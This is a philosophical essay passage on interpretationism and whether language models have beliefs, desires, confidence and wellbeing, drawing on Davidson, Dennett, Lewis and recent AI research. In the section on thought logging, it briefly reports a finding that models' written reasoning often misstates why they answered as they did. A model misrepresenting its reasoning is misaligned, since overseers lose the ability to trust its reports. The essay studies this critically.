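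Davidson agreed that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a speaker means and believes, but he demanded more of the speaker than Dennett did. He thought that only a creature with language has beliefs, because believing something requires understanding that it could be false, and that this understanding comes from communicating with others. He also thought the creature needs a history of contact with the world, so that nobody can have a thought about squid unless the thought traces back causally to actual squid.

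Finally, the creature must share a world with another speaker, a condition that Davidson called triangulation. When a child says "dog" as a dog runs in, the causes of her word include the dog, the light it reflects and the pattern on her retina. If we consider only the child, it is hard to say which of these she is talking about. If her mother also sees the dog, and each of them notices how the other responds to it, the dog is the common cause of their responses, and Davidson took the word to be about that cause. The argument is more convincing for first words than for later ones, since a diver can think about a fish that nobody else has seen, although she first learned to talk about fish with other people.

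Lewis let the interpreter use facts about Karl's internal states as well as his behavior. He took beliefs and desires to be whatever states best fit their common-sense roles, so a system could behave just like Karl and still have no beliefs if nothing inside it played those roles.

### Davidson on Turing's test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 percent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes.

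Davidson discussed the proposal in "Turing's Test". He agreed with Turing that what a thinker is made of doesn't matter, and said that if a friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still regard the friend as a person. But he simplified the test by leaving out the human competitor, since an object might think even if we could easily tell it from a person. In his version, the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it thinks.

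Suppose an object in Turing's test gives sensible answers in English. Davidson accepted that knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible for the answers, because otherwise they would be too great a coincidence. But the knowledge may belong to a programmer, who understood how words relate to things and gave the object only relations among words. The interrogator can then learn from the answers, as he could from a railway timetable, without having any reason to think the object means anything by them. To find out whether it does, he has to see how its words depend on events that he can also observe, which typed messages don't show him. Davidson therefore objected that the test hides too much of what goes on outside the object, and he didn't ask to see inside it.

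Davidson therefore wanted to let the interrogator watch the object interact with the world. Even if a computer had sensors and output "That's a dog" whenever a dog was near, he would not conclude that it meant dog. He imagined a man who has met only "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this man sees his first dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word means cog. There is even less reason to think that a computer with no experience of dogs or cogs means dog. Davidson concluded that a machine could think, but only if a human interpreter could understand its thoughts, which would require the machine to have a suitable history and a body like a person's in important respects.

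Davidson also held that nothing can have just one belief. A computer may output that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8.30, but it doesn't know this if it has no idea what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Current language models come much closer to meeting this requirement than the computers he knew, since they can answer questions about all three. Their history also differs, because programmers didn't supply the relations among their words, and many models have learned from photographs of dogs as well as sentences about them. Training on text alone would probably not have satisfied Davidson, who said that knowledge of dogs could play a role somewhere in a computer's history without the computer knowing anything about dogs. Learning from photographs is closer to what he wanted, and a robot that learned by handling things would be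 closer still.

Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, calls this reasoning from causal history "entirely fallacious", though he grants that some concepts depend partly on a causal connection between the thinker and the object. If only some do, a machine without the right history might lack the concept of a dog but still think about numbers. Davidson's best answer is his claim that beliefs come in large groups. If so, someone who has never encountered anything countable may not have thoughts about numbers either, though Davidson would need to show that.

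### A thermostat, a stored table and Swampman

As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, Dennett requires that attributing beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A simple thermostat fails this test. Saying that it turns on the heating below 20 degrees predicts what it will do as easily as saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warm, and knowing how it works also lets us predict what will happen if a wire breaks. The thermostat also fails Davidson's test, because it has no language, and Lewis's, because its states play hardly any of the roles that common sense gives to beliefs.

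Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it. Two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, even though only one of them is intelligent. Block supported this with an imagined machine that looks up every reply in a table. Its programmers list every possible hour-long conversation and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. The machine would converse sensibly for an hour, even though the programmers had done all the thinking.

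Nobody could build such a table. Even if a person could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each turn, twenty turns would allow 10⁶⁰ different series of messages, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. But Block's machine seems possible in principle, and it is a problem for Dennett's version. Lederman and Mahowald say that ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, has no beliefs because the hypothesis that it is a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. Block's machine doesn't make such mistakes. For an hour, treating it as rational predicts its behavior accurately and is much easier than searching the table, so it seems to count as a believer.

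A follower of Dennett can reply that any machine we could build would have to converse in some other way. That is a good reason to treat sensible conversation as evidence of thought. But interpretationism is a claim about what it is to have beliefs, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample.

Davidson can exclude the machine because it has never learned anything from contact with the world. Lewis can exclude it for a reason closer to Block's. The machine may print that the man left his hamburger, and later that he went home hungry, but it prints the second statement because the programmers stored both lines in the same conversation, not because of any belief about the hamburger.

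Davidson's Swampman presents the reverse problem, since its internal workings are as they should be. Lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy seems to recognise Davidson's friends and answers them in what sounds like English. Davidson said that it has no thoughts, because it has never seen or heard of any of the things it seems to be talking about. Its strange origin was not in itself his objection.

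Davidson's conclusion that Swampman has no thoughts is hard to accept. Swampman would drive to Davidson's house, avoid the other cars, and apologise for being late. Dennett's method predicts all this as well as it would have predicted Davidson's behaviour, so on Dennett's version Swampman has beliefs. It is less clear whether he has them on Lewis's version. Swampman has all the right inner causes and effects, but Lewis's principle of charity is based on what we would believe if we had Karl's history, and Swampman has hardly any history. Davidson's view is more plausible about particular friends. Swampman can't remember meeting them, because he never did. But we can deny that he remembers anyone and still hold that he believes there is a car in front of him.

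The three versions seem to give these verdicts:

| | Dennett | Davidson | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No beliefs | No beliefs | No beliefs |
| Block's machine | Beliefs, at least for the hour | No beliefs, because it has no suitable history | No beliefs, because nothing inside it plays their role |
| Swampman | Beliefs | No beliefs at first | Probably beliefs |

Only Lewis makes internal functional role part of what it takes to have a belief. For Dennett, the inside of a system matters only because it affects what the system does or would do. Davidson's requirement resembles a long-armed role that extends into the past, but it places few constraints on how the inner states work. Someone who accepts functional role semantics can therefore be an interpretationist of Lewis's kind, but has to reject Dennett's version if it implies that the table has beliefs.

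### Representations, actions and observations

In recent work on language models, philosophers disagree about what is inside the models and about whether it matters. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models represent the world internally, and whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. From existing theories they collect five conditions on representations, which should:

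- carry information about the world;
- affect what the system does;
- take part in familiar kinds of reasoning;
- have a structure that mirrors what they represent;
- result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet all five. Part of their evidence comes from the Othello network. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and when researchers left one of these out of the training games, the network did just as well in games that began with it. They also describe a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a certain point, like the hours on a clock. At first it got every training sum right but did badly on new ones, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and could solve new sums too. These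 results show that training can produce more than memorisation. But both networks had a single narrow task, so the results don't show how much a chatbot relies on memorisation when it answers a particular question.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about actions. They don't think it matters that most models can only produce text, because a person who did nothing but type could still have beliefs and desires. There is also evidence that models adjust what they do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An earlier version of ChatGPT made higher offers after playing the responder. Coding agents, which are models with access to files and other tools, now break a large task into steps, test their code and change the plan when something fails. We naturally explain this by saying that the agent wants the program to work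 and believes that a file contains an error.

An agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and many agents keep no memory from one session to the next. Neither fact seems to rule out beliefs and goals, since employees also take on goals that others set, and people with severe amnesia still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein take more seriously the objection that a small change in the wording of a request can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to say what the model wants. They suggest that each session may involve a different agent with its own goals, or that all the varied behaviour may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. But unless we can say in advance what would please the user, attributing that goal to the model explains no more than saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground.

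Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that we have a belief only if we can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it might seem unable to revise its beliefs in this way. They reply that a model can take account of new evidence in its prompt, at least until the conversation ends. This reasonably defends the claim that a model has active beliefs, but not that it has beliefs stored in its weights. They conclude that models have internal representations, but leave open whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

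In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reach the much stronger conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They begin with ordinary observations instead of a theory of belief, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers us when we ask for the capital of France. They add assumptions about how mental abilities depend on one another, and infer from ChatGPT's ability to answer questions and make suggestions that it has beliefs and desires. They say their argument does not presuppose functionalism.

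Cappelen and Dever accuse many sceptics of a "just an X" fallacy, which is to conclude that a model is just a text predictor because it predicts text. The same reasoning would imply that a hundred-dollar bill has no value because it is just dyed linen and cotton. Other sceptics infer from a model's mistakes that it has no mind, but children also invent things and wander off in the middle of conversations, and they have minds.

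Both criticisms seem right, but they only remove reasons for denying that models have minds. The positive argument depends on the observation that ChatGPT understands our questions, and someone talking to Block's machine would say the same about it. So either the machine's stored table understands too, or facts about a system's inner workings can show that such observations are mistaken. If they can, we can't settle what a language model understands just by talking to it.

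### Names that models invent

Lederman and Mahowald offer a different argument for attributing beliefs and intentions to models. They first defend "bibliotechnism", the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs of its own. A machine's words can inherit their reference from its training text, as their example of a program that prints "Shakespeare" showed, but a new name can't get its reference this way.

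When asked to pick a historical figure, invent a name for the person, and state some facts about them, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him in the training text. In another case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which nobody could have referred to before because they did not exist.

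Perhaps the reference comes from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **The people who gave feedback in training.** Models without this training could probably do the task too.
- **The developers.** A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred.
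- **The user.** A random process might happen to produce the same request, and the new name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, we could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not have said a word of English.

If the model has intentions, we can explain new names in the usual way: someone introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. On this account, GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationism makes it easier to attribute such an intention, because it doesn't require the model to be conscious or to have any special inner state. Lederman and Mahowald think that attributing beliefs and intentions to models predicts their behavior well enough to justify doing so. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it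 will say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We can easily predict this by supposing that the model believes what it was told, but nobody could predict it by calculating with the weights. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge.

The argument depends on the judgment that the new names refer, which a sceptic can reject. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the reply that most of a model's text has meaning but its new names don't. The Robespierre case also has a simpler explanation. The words "Committee of Public Safety" and "Thermidorian Reaction" inherit their reference from the training text, and readers can use them to work out who fits the description. "Marion Starlight" might then just be short for "the person who did all this". The picture is harder to explain this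 way, because the model has to keep using each name for the same part. But we can still ask whether this consistency requires an intention or only a record of which label goes with which part.

### Quasi-beliefs and make-believe

Programmers don't need a theory of belief to find out whether a model "thinks" that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a more cautious vocabulary for such cases. A system has a "quasi-belief" that something is so if its behaviour is interpretable as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists say the same about belief itself, but Chalmers is defining a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. He also argues that we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract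 model or the hardware. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that different sessions involve different agents.

DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes minds too widely. It allows us to say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, or that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to find dust, when the machine may just be processing data about positions or surfaces. DeVita adds that explanations based on quasi-beliefs are empty, because they use psychological terms without attributing any real psychology. DeVita instead describes a system by how its queries, stored information and outputs are related. For example, a belief-like state uses the stored information to map a query to an output, and attaches a degree of certainty between 0 and 1.

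Dennett's comparison already excludes simple vacuum cleaners, if we can predict them just as easily from the rules they follow. Deep Blue is a better example, since its opponents couldn't work through its calculations and had to ask what a good player would do. It might have known how to play chess as well as processing data, so the fact that it processed data isn't an objection. Davidson's objection was more specific. He denied that such computers play chess because he thought a player must want to win, and must know what games and rules are in general to understand winning. This reason applies much less clearly to language models, which can discuss games and rules at length.

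DeVita is right that psychological words can mislead. If we say that a model is afraid, people may expect it to have everything that goes with fear in an animal. But the proposed replacement doesn't explain why a piece of stored information is about Turin rather than something else. The term "quasi-belief" doesn't explain this either, but using it makes clear which predictions someone is making.

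Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that what chatbots write is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe. Mallory starts from three reasons for denying it literal meaning: chatbots may lack the right causal or social connections to things, they don't intend to communicate, and they don't follow conventions, since following a convention requires that one could have done otherwise. Mallory applies the theory only to the chatbots that existed in 2023.

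In a theatre, a banana can serve as the dagger that kills Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. If someone says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we pretend that Italy is a boot and learn where the town is. We can likewise pretend that a chatbot is telling us the capital of Burkina Faso and learn that it is Ouagadougou. Mallory uses the theory to defend the secretary of ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. The secretary had watched him develop the program, but soon after she started using it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such people were deluded, but Mallory thinks the secretary was imagining a listener, much as people cry at films without believing that anyone has died.

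That account of the secretary is kinder and quite plausible, but it is less plausible for somebody who asks a chatbot for a train connection and is not aware of pretending. Cappelen and Dever reject the appeal to pretence altogether. Mallory's theory also has the weaknesses of the three reasons it starts from. If a model's states have functional roles that give them content, as functional role semantics allows, we need not treat the answer "Ouagadougou" as fiction.

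### From desires to wellbeing

If some AI systems have desires, it may matter to them whether they get what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini develop this idea for language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant's program records its observations as sentences, and a language model uses the important ones to plan the inhabitant's next day. One inhabitant's initial description gave it the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans.

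A simple version of the argument is:

1. Some language agents have desires.
2. Anything that has desires is better off, other things being equal, if they are satisfied.
3. So some language agents have wellbeing.

The first premise depends on what a desire is. On the theory that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat as standard, a system's desires are defined by what it is disposed to bring about, so the agent that planned the party seems to have desires. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, so if language agents feel nothing, they desire nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that people can want to do their duty without taking any pleasure in it. Eric Schwitzgebel similarly counts dispositions to have experiences as part of belief, so on his theory an agent without experiences could at most be a borderline believer.

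The standard theory may make desires too easy to have. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on some versions of the theory, a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs if it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goal. If such a program also has desires, the second premise implies that things can go well or badly for software that plays a basic video game. Many people would rather reject one of the premises. Davidson's version of interpretationism gives them a reason to reject the first, because the inhabitants of Smallville have only encountered descriptions of parties.

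The main objection, which is to the second premise, is that nothing can be good or bad for a system that has no experiences, however many desires it has. One response is that unsatisfied desires can harm people without affecting what they experience. Suppose a novelist wants readers to enjoy her book after her death, and the last copy burns without her ever hearing of it. Many who think that wellbeing consists in satisfied desires would say that her life has gone worse. A critic can accept this but reply that the novelist is capable of experience, and that if the agent in Smallville isn't, an empty party isn't bad for it. Without claiming to prove that AI systems have wellbeing, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that our uncertainty is already a reason to reconsider how we treat them.

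## Using charity on opaque AI systems

When Mara worked out Ona's language, she relied on the fact that Ona accepted "Tomo bru" when the boy was wet and rejected it when he was dry. That pattern would have been an extraordinary coincidence if Ona couldn't see the boy or meant nothing by the words. But a language model's answers sound sensible because people with beliefs wrote most of the text it learned from, and training adjusted the model until it continued such text convincingly. It would therefore probably give sensible answers whether or not it had beliefs of its own.

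Suppose Mara is initially 50 percent confident that a subject has the beliefs that best fit its answers. She thinks the probability of Ona's answers is 0.9 if Ona has those beliefs and 0.01 if she doesn't. After hearing the answers, Mara should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 99 percent, confident that Ona has the beliefs. For a language model, Mara might keep the first probability at 0.9 but set the second at 0.6, because imitation could produce the same answers. She should then be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent, confident that the model has the beliefs. These figures are invented, but they show how a model's answers can fit an interpretation as well as Ona's do and still support it much less.

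*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) raises a similar worry about what models report about themselves. If a person says she is 75 percent sure of something, that is normally evidence that she is. A model learned to produce such sentences from people, through mechanisms unlike theirs, and its report may show only that. Keeling and Street therefore set these reports aside, though they allow that some might count as evidence in the right circumstances. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns that the better models imitate human language, the more inclined we are to overestimate how human-like they are. An interpreter will therefore be most tempted to be charitable to the models whose good sense is easiest to explain by imitation.

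Models may still have beliefs, since a model might predict text well partly by keeping track of what is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people still came to track the truth about some things. But an interpreter needs evidence of belief that imitation alone would not produce, such as good answers to questions unlike any in the training text.

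She also can't use the standard ways of getting people to reveal what they believe, such as paying them for accurate forecasts under a rule called the Brier score. Someone who reports a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Suppose a cook is 70 percent sure that the oven is on. If she reports 0.7, she can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars. If she exaggerates and reports 1, she can expect only 0.70 dollars, so she does best by reporting what she thinks. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But unlike Mara with Ona, engineers can read and change every number inside a model, and can ask it the same question many times without it remembering the earlier attempts.

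### Choosing a subject

Mara never had to ask who was accepting her sentences, but someone interpreting a chatbot might be interpreting the network, a character the network is playing, or whatever takes part in one particular conversation.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player in the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start and answers questions about it, but a chatbot makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and every answer rules out some of the remaining objects. Suppose it has said that the object is a food, is eaten hot, and comes in a bun. A charitable interpreter might conclude that the chatbot was thinking of a hamburger all along, since that would make every answer true. But if we went back to the same point in the game and asked again what the object was, it might say "a hot dog". According to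 the paper, a chatbot likewise keeps open a set of characters that fit the conversation so far, and never commits to one. The paper does not claim that the network explicitly represents these characters. The comparison doesn't hold for every chatbot, since one that can write private notes could choose an object and record it.

Chalmers takes the subject to be an entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which affects what counts as an inconsistency. If a model outputs a claim on Monday and the opposite claim in a new conversation on Tuesday, the network has contradicted itself. But if each conversation has its own subject, two subjects have disagreed, which is no more irrational than two people disagreeing.

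Charity can't determine which subject to interpret, because it favours consistent subjects and an interpreter can always get more consistency by dividing the subject further. If she kept dividing, every answer would have its own subject, which would never contradict itself but would be useless for prediction. She therefore has to choose a subject on other grounds. A company deciding whether to deploy a model needs to predict future conversations, so it should interpret whatever stays the same between conversations. A customer who wants to know whether a chatbot has taken in what she said about her peanut allergy should interpret the instance she is talking to.

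### Mistakes with unfamiliar causes

The principle of humanity tells interpreters to attribute the mistakes they would have made in the subject's place. That worked for Ona's belief about the moon, but it is much harder to imagine having learned everything by predicting the next token in an enormous body of text.

A bilingual person who learns a new fact about cheese knows it whether the word used is "cheese" or "fromage". Chalmers reports that when researchers edit the facts a model has stored, the edits seem to attach to words rather than concepts, and the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. An interpreter who relied on the principle of humanity would look for a human reason for this separation. She might suppose that the model thinks French cheese is a different kind of thing, and so attribute a belief that has nothing to do with the mistake. Before she can use the principle,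 she needs to know what kinds of mistakes the model makes and why.

### One claim in two wordings

Suppose a restaurant uses a model to answer its cooks' questions. One cook asks, "Does freezing kill the bacteria in minced beef?" and the model says yes. Another asks, "Do the bacteria in minced beef survive freezing?" and it says yes again. (Most of them do survive, and they start to multiply when the meat thaws.) There are at least four ways to interpret the two answers:

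- The model has inconsistent beliefs. It believes that freezing kills the bacteria and also that they survive, and each question brings up only one of these beliefs.
- The model means something unusual by "kill". If it means "stop from multiplying", both answers are true.
- The model is playing two characters. It answers the first question like a home cook and the second like a food inspector.
- The model has no belief about the matter. "Yes" is just a likely word after a question of either form.

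Under simple charity, an interpreter would choose the unusual meaning, because it makes the model right both times. But she could explain away almost any contradiction by inventing a new meaning for a word, so she needs independent evidence. Any two of the readings predict different results on at least one test.

| Readings | Test | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent beliefs or unusual meaning | Rewording: ask whether bacteria that freezing has killed can multiply when the meat thaws. | If "kill" has the unusual meaning, the model says yes and sees no conflict. If its beliefs are inconsistent, it withdraws one of them. |
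| Inconsistent beliefs or role play | Stakes: say that a hospital kitchen will rely on the answer. | If the beliefs are inconsistent, each question still gets the same answer. If the model is playing characters, it drops the home cook's answer. |
| Inconsistent beliefs or no belief | Consequences for action: have the model write cooking instructions after each question. | If it has the beliefs, it allows rare hamburgers after the first question and forbids them after the second. If it has none, its answers don't guide the instructions. |
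| Unusual meaning or role play | Rewording: ask both questions in an inspector's style. | If "kill" has the unusual meaning, the model still says yes twice. If it is playing an inspector, it says no to the first question. |
| Unusual meaning or no belief | Consequences for action: have it write instructions again. | If "kill" has the unusual meaning, the model requires thorough cooking after both questions, because it believes the bacteria survive. If it has no belief, the instructions vary with irrelevant details. |
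| Role play or no belief | Intervention: change the internal states that distinguish the two styles, but not the question. | If the model is playing characters, its answer changes along with its other opinions about food. If it has no belief, there is no such pattern. |

The tests are less decisive than they look in a table. Mentioning a hospital raises the stakes, but it may also prompt the model to sound like an inspector. An engineer could check this by mentioning a hospital when nothing depends on the answer, such as in a question about a short story set in one. More than one reading can also be true at once, since a character may have inconsistent beliefs.

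Chalmers suggests a milder version of the first reading, in which a model whose verdict depends on the prompt may be in a state that Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". Someone who grew up hearing that freezing kills germs, and later took a course in food safety, may have no definite belief about frozen beef. She may act on one belief at home and another at work.

### Measuring confidence

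Perhaps the model's confidence that freezing kills bacteria is only 55 percent, so the wording alone can change its answer. Scientists have three main ways of measuring a model's confidence in a claim, and Keeling and Street doubt all of them.

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in a claim is to ask it. But a model chooses its words by weighted random sampling, so it may say 75 percent now and 60 percent a minute later. This variation is not a serious objection by itself, because the average of many answers can still be accurate. The more serious worry, which Keeling and Street credit to Stephanie Lin and colleagues, is that a model could produce well-calibrated figures by imitating a well-calibrated forecaster, whatever its own degree of confidence. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the claims to which she gives a probability of 80 percent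 are true.

A second method is to ask the question many times and count the answers. The count depends partly on a setting called the temperature, which the user controls. The network gives each possible token k a score x_k, and the temperature T determines how these scores become probabilities:

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T)

If "yes" scores 2, "no" scores 1 and we ignore all other tokens, "yes" has a probability of 73 percent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this rises to 88 percent, and at 2 it falls to 62 percent. The model's opinion about bacteria presumably doesn't change when a user changes the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is typically 1, and sampling from all tokens instead of only the most likely ones. That removes the distortion, but they still find no good explanation of why the frequency of an answer should match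 the model's confidence in it.

Finally, an engineer can read off the probability of "yes" without sampling any answers. But this is the probability of a word, and a belief is about a proposition, which the model could also affirm by saying "sure" or "absolutely". She could divide the total probability of the affirmative words by the total for affirmative and negative words together. If the affirmative words total 0.6 and the negative words 0.2, the result is 0.75. But this leaves out "probably", which also expresses an opinion, and nobody knows how to combine a 12 percent chance of "probably" with a 70 percent chance of "yes". The result also changes when she rewords the question, which is the problem she started with. She could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street would want a reason to think that the average measures confidence.

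They conclude that models may have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do have them, attributions based on current methods could be generally false.

### From behaviour to computation

All these measurements start from the model's output. Davidson's interpreter also worked from behaviour, whereas Lewis's could use every physical fact about Karl. Chalmers proposes a third project, computational interpretation, which involves working out a network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. Lewis admitted that his project was not a real-life task, but it could become one for a network.

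Chalmers would like them to build a "thought logging" system, which would use these facts to produce a running list of the model's attitudes. In his example of a chess program, the log records the goal of winning the game, the judgment, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that bacteria survive freezing arguably also believes that bacteria survive freezing or the moon is wet, and endlessly many other such things. The log would therefore have to record only active or important attitudes. He would also like it to include the model's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

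With a reliable log, the engineer could interpret the two answers about beef directly. If the log showed that the system judged during both answers that the bacteria survive, she could rule out inconsistent beliefs. If it also showed that the system had the goal of sounding like a home cook during the first answer, she would have good evidence of role play.

No current method comes close to producing such a log. A standard probe has to be trained separately for every proposition, on examples that researchers already know to be true or false. A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable log either, since Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that it often misstates why the model gave its answer. In 2024, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover a whole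 proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. This is closer to a log than a list of active concepts is, but it works only for kinds of fact that the researchers chose in advance.

Even with a complete record of the computation, an interpreter would have to decide which states count as beliefs and what they are about. The same problem arose with the stored numbers for the hamburger and the salad, which could have stood for how good or how bad each option was. Computational interpretation therefore gives her many more facts, but she still needs something like charity to interpret them.

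### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a model is a belief. They have in mind a state that marks sentences as true or false, and a state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state marks sentences correctly on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: its markings are consistent, extend to sentences built with words like "and" and "not", and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence.
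- Uniformity: engineers can read the state in the same way whatever the subject, whether it is cities, numbers or job applicants.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy restates the part of charity that aims at truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein note. Like Mara, they start with obvious matters. An interpreter should ask whether there are chairs in the room before asking about monetary policy. They considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable, which would have been closer to Lewis's charity and to the principle of humanity, but rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and true beliefs do more to explain a model's success. The frozen beef example shows the drawback of that decision. A model that has read many claims that freezing kills germs might reasonably believe them, but this belief would lower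 its score on an accuracy test that included the question.

Coherence restates Davidson's principle of the same name. It applies directly to the two wordings, because a state that marked the same claim true in one wording and false in the other would be a poor candidate for a belief.

Use partly restates Lewis's rationalization principle, that beliefs should make sense of what the subject does. But unlike charity alone, it also requires an inner state that affects the output, since Block's machine can seem perfectly sensible without one. Engineers can test for use by intervening on that state. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined examples, someone who wants to save money asks a model whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. An engineer shifts the state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false. If the model now recommends the $75 one because it is cheaper, it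 was probably using that state as a belief.

Uniformity has nothing to do with charity. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, because we couldn't find a belief state that the model encoded differently for each topic. That seems a good reason to hope for uniformity but a poor reason to deny that a model without it has beliefs.

No single standard is enough to identify belief. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein then tested such probes on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently picked up a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but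 was not truth. Coherence alone doesn't identify belief either, because a state that marked what is true in some imaginary world could also be perfectly consistent.

The fall in accuracy shows that the probes gave inconsistent results, but it does not show that the models had inconsistent beliefs. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests that models encode truth along two directions, one for truth in general and another that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe that does not separate the two will give conflicting results even if the model's own states are consistent. The tests by Mancoridis and colleagues are better evidence about the models because they compared each model's outputs with one another. Models that reason at length before answering were far more consistent than the others in classifying their own examples, though this result concerned the use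 of concepts rather than factual beliefs.

### Whether internal methods need behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that a state could meet standards like these without being a belief. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. A cook may treat all raw chicken as contaminated when she washes her hands, without believing that all of it is. Her acceptances guide what she does and have to be fairly coherent, so an engineer using a probe could easily mistake one for a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. But some philosophers think beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs. An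 engineer who probes a model in a single setting can't discover either kind of variation.

Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin with behaviour in many contexts. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They also want severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They give the example of a 2025 study in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on moral and political questions and then observed related choices. For instance, the researchers might ask a model whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then have it choose between single-use and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about a topic, their stated views shifted significantly, and their choices shifted to match.

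This is worth knowing before deploying a model for long conversations, and nobody had to look inside the models to find it. But it doesn't show whether the models' beliefs changed or the models only went along with what they had been reading. Friedman and Duede accept this, and say we can state the result without mentioning belief.

The best reply to them is that engineers can study a model's behaviour and its internal states together. Herrmann and Levinstein's test for use measures how behaviour changes when an engineer alters a state, and she can repeat it in as many contexts as she likes. Suppose a model treats a batch of beef as contaminated when the customer is ill, but not otherwise. She can't tell from its behaviour alone whether its belief changes or it is only being careful. If the state that seems to encode its beliefs marks "this beef is contaminated" as false in both cases, the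 model is probably accepting the claim without believing it when the risk is high. If the state changes as well, she has to consider whether the state encoded acceptance all along.

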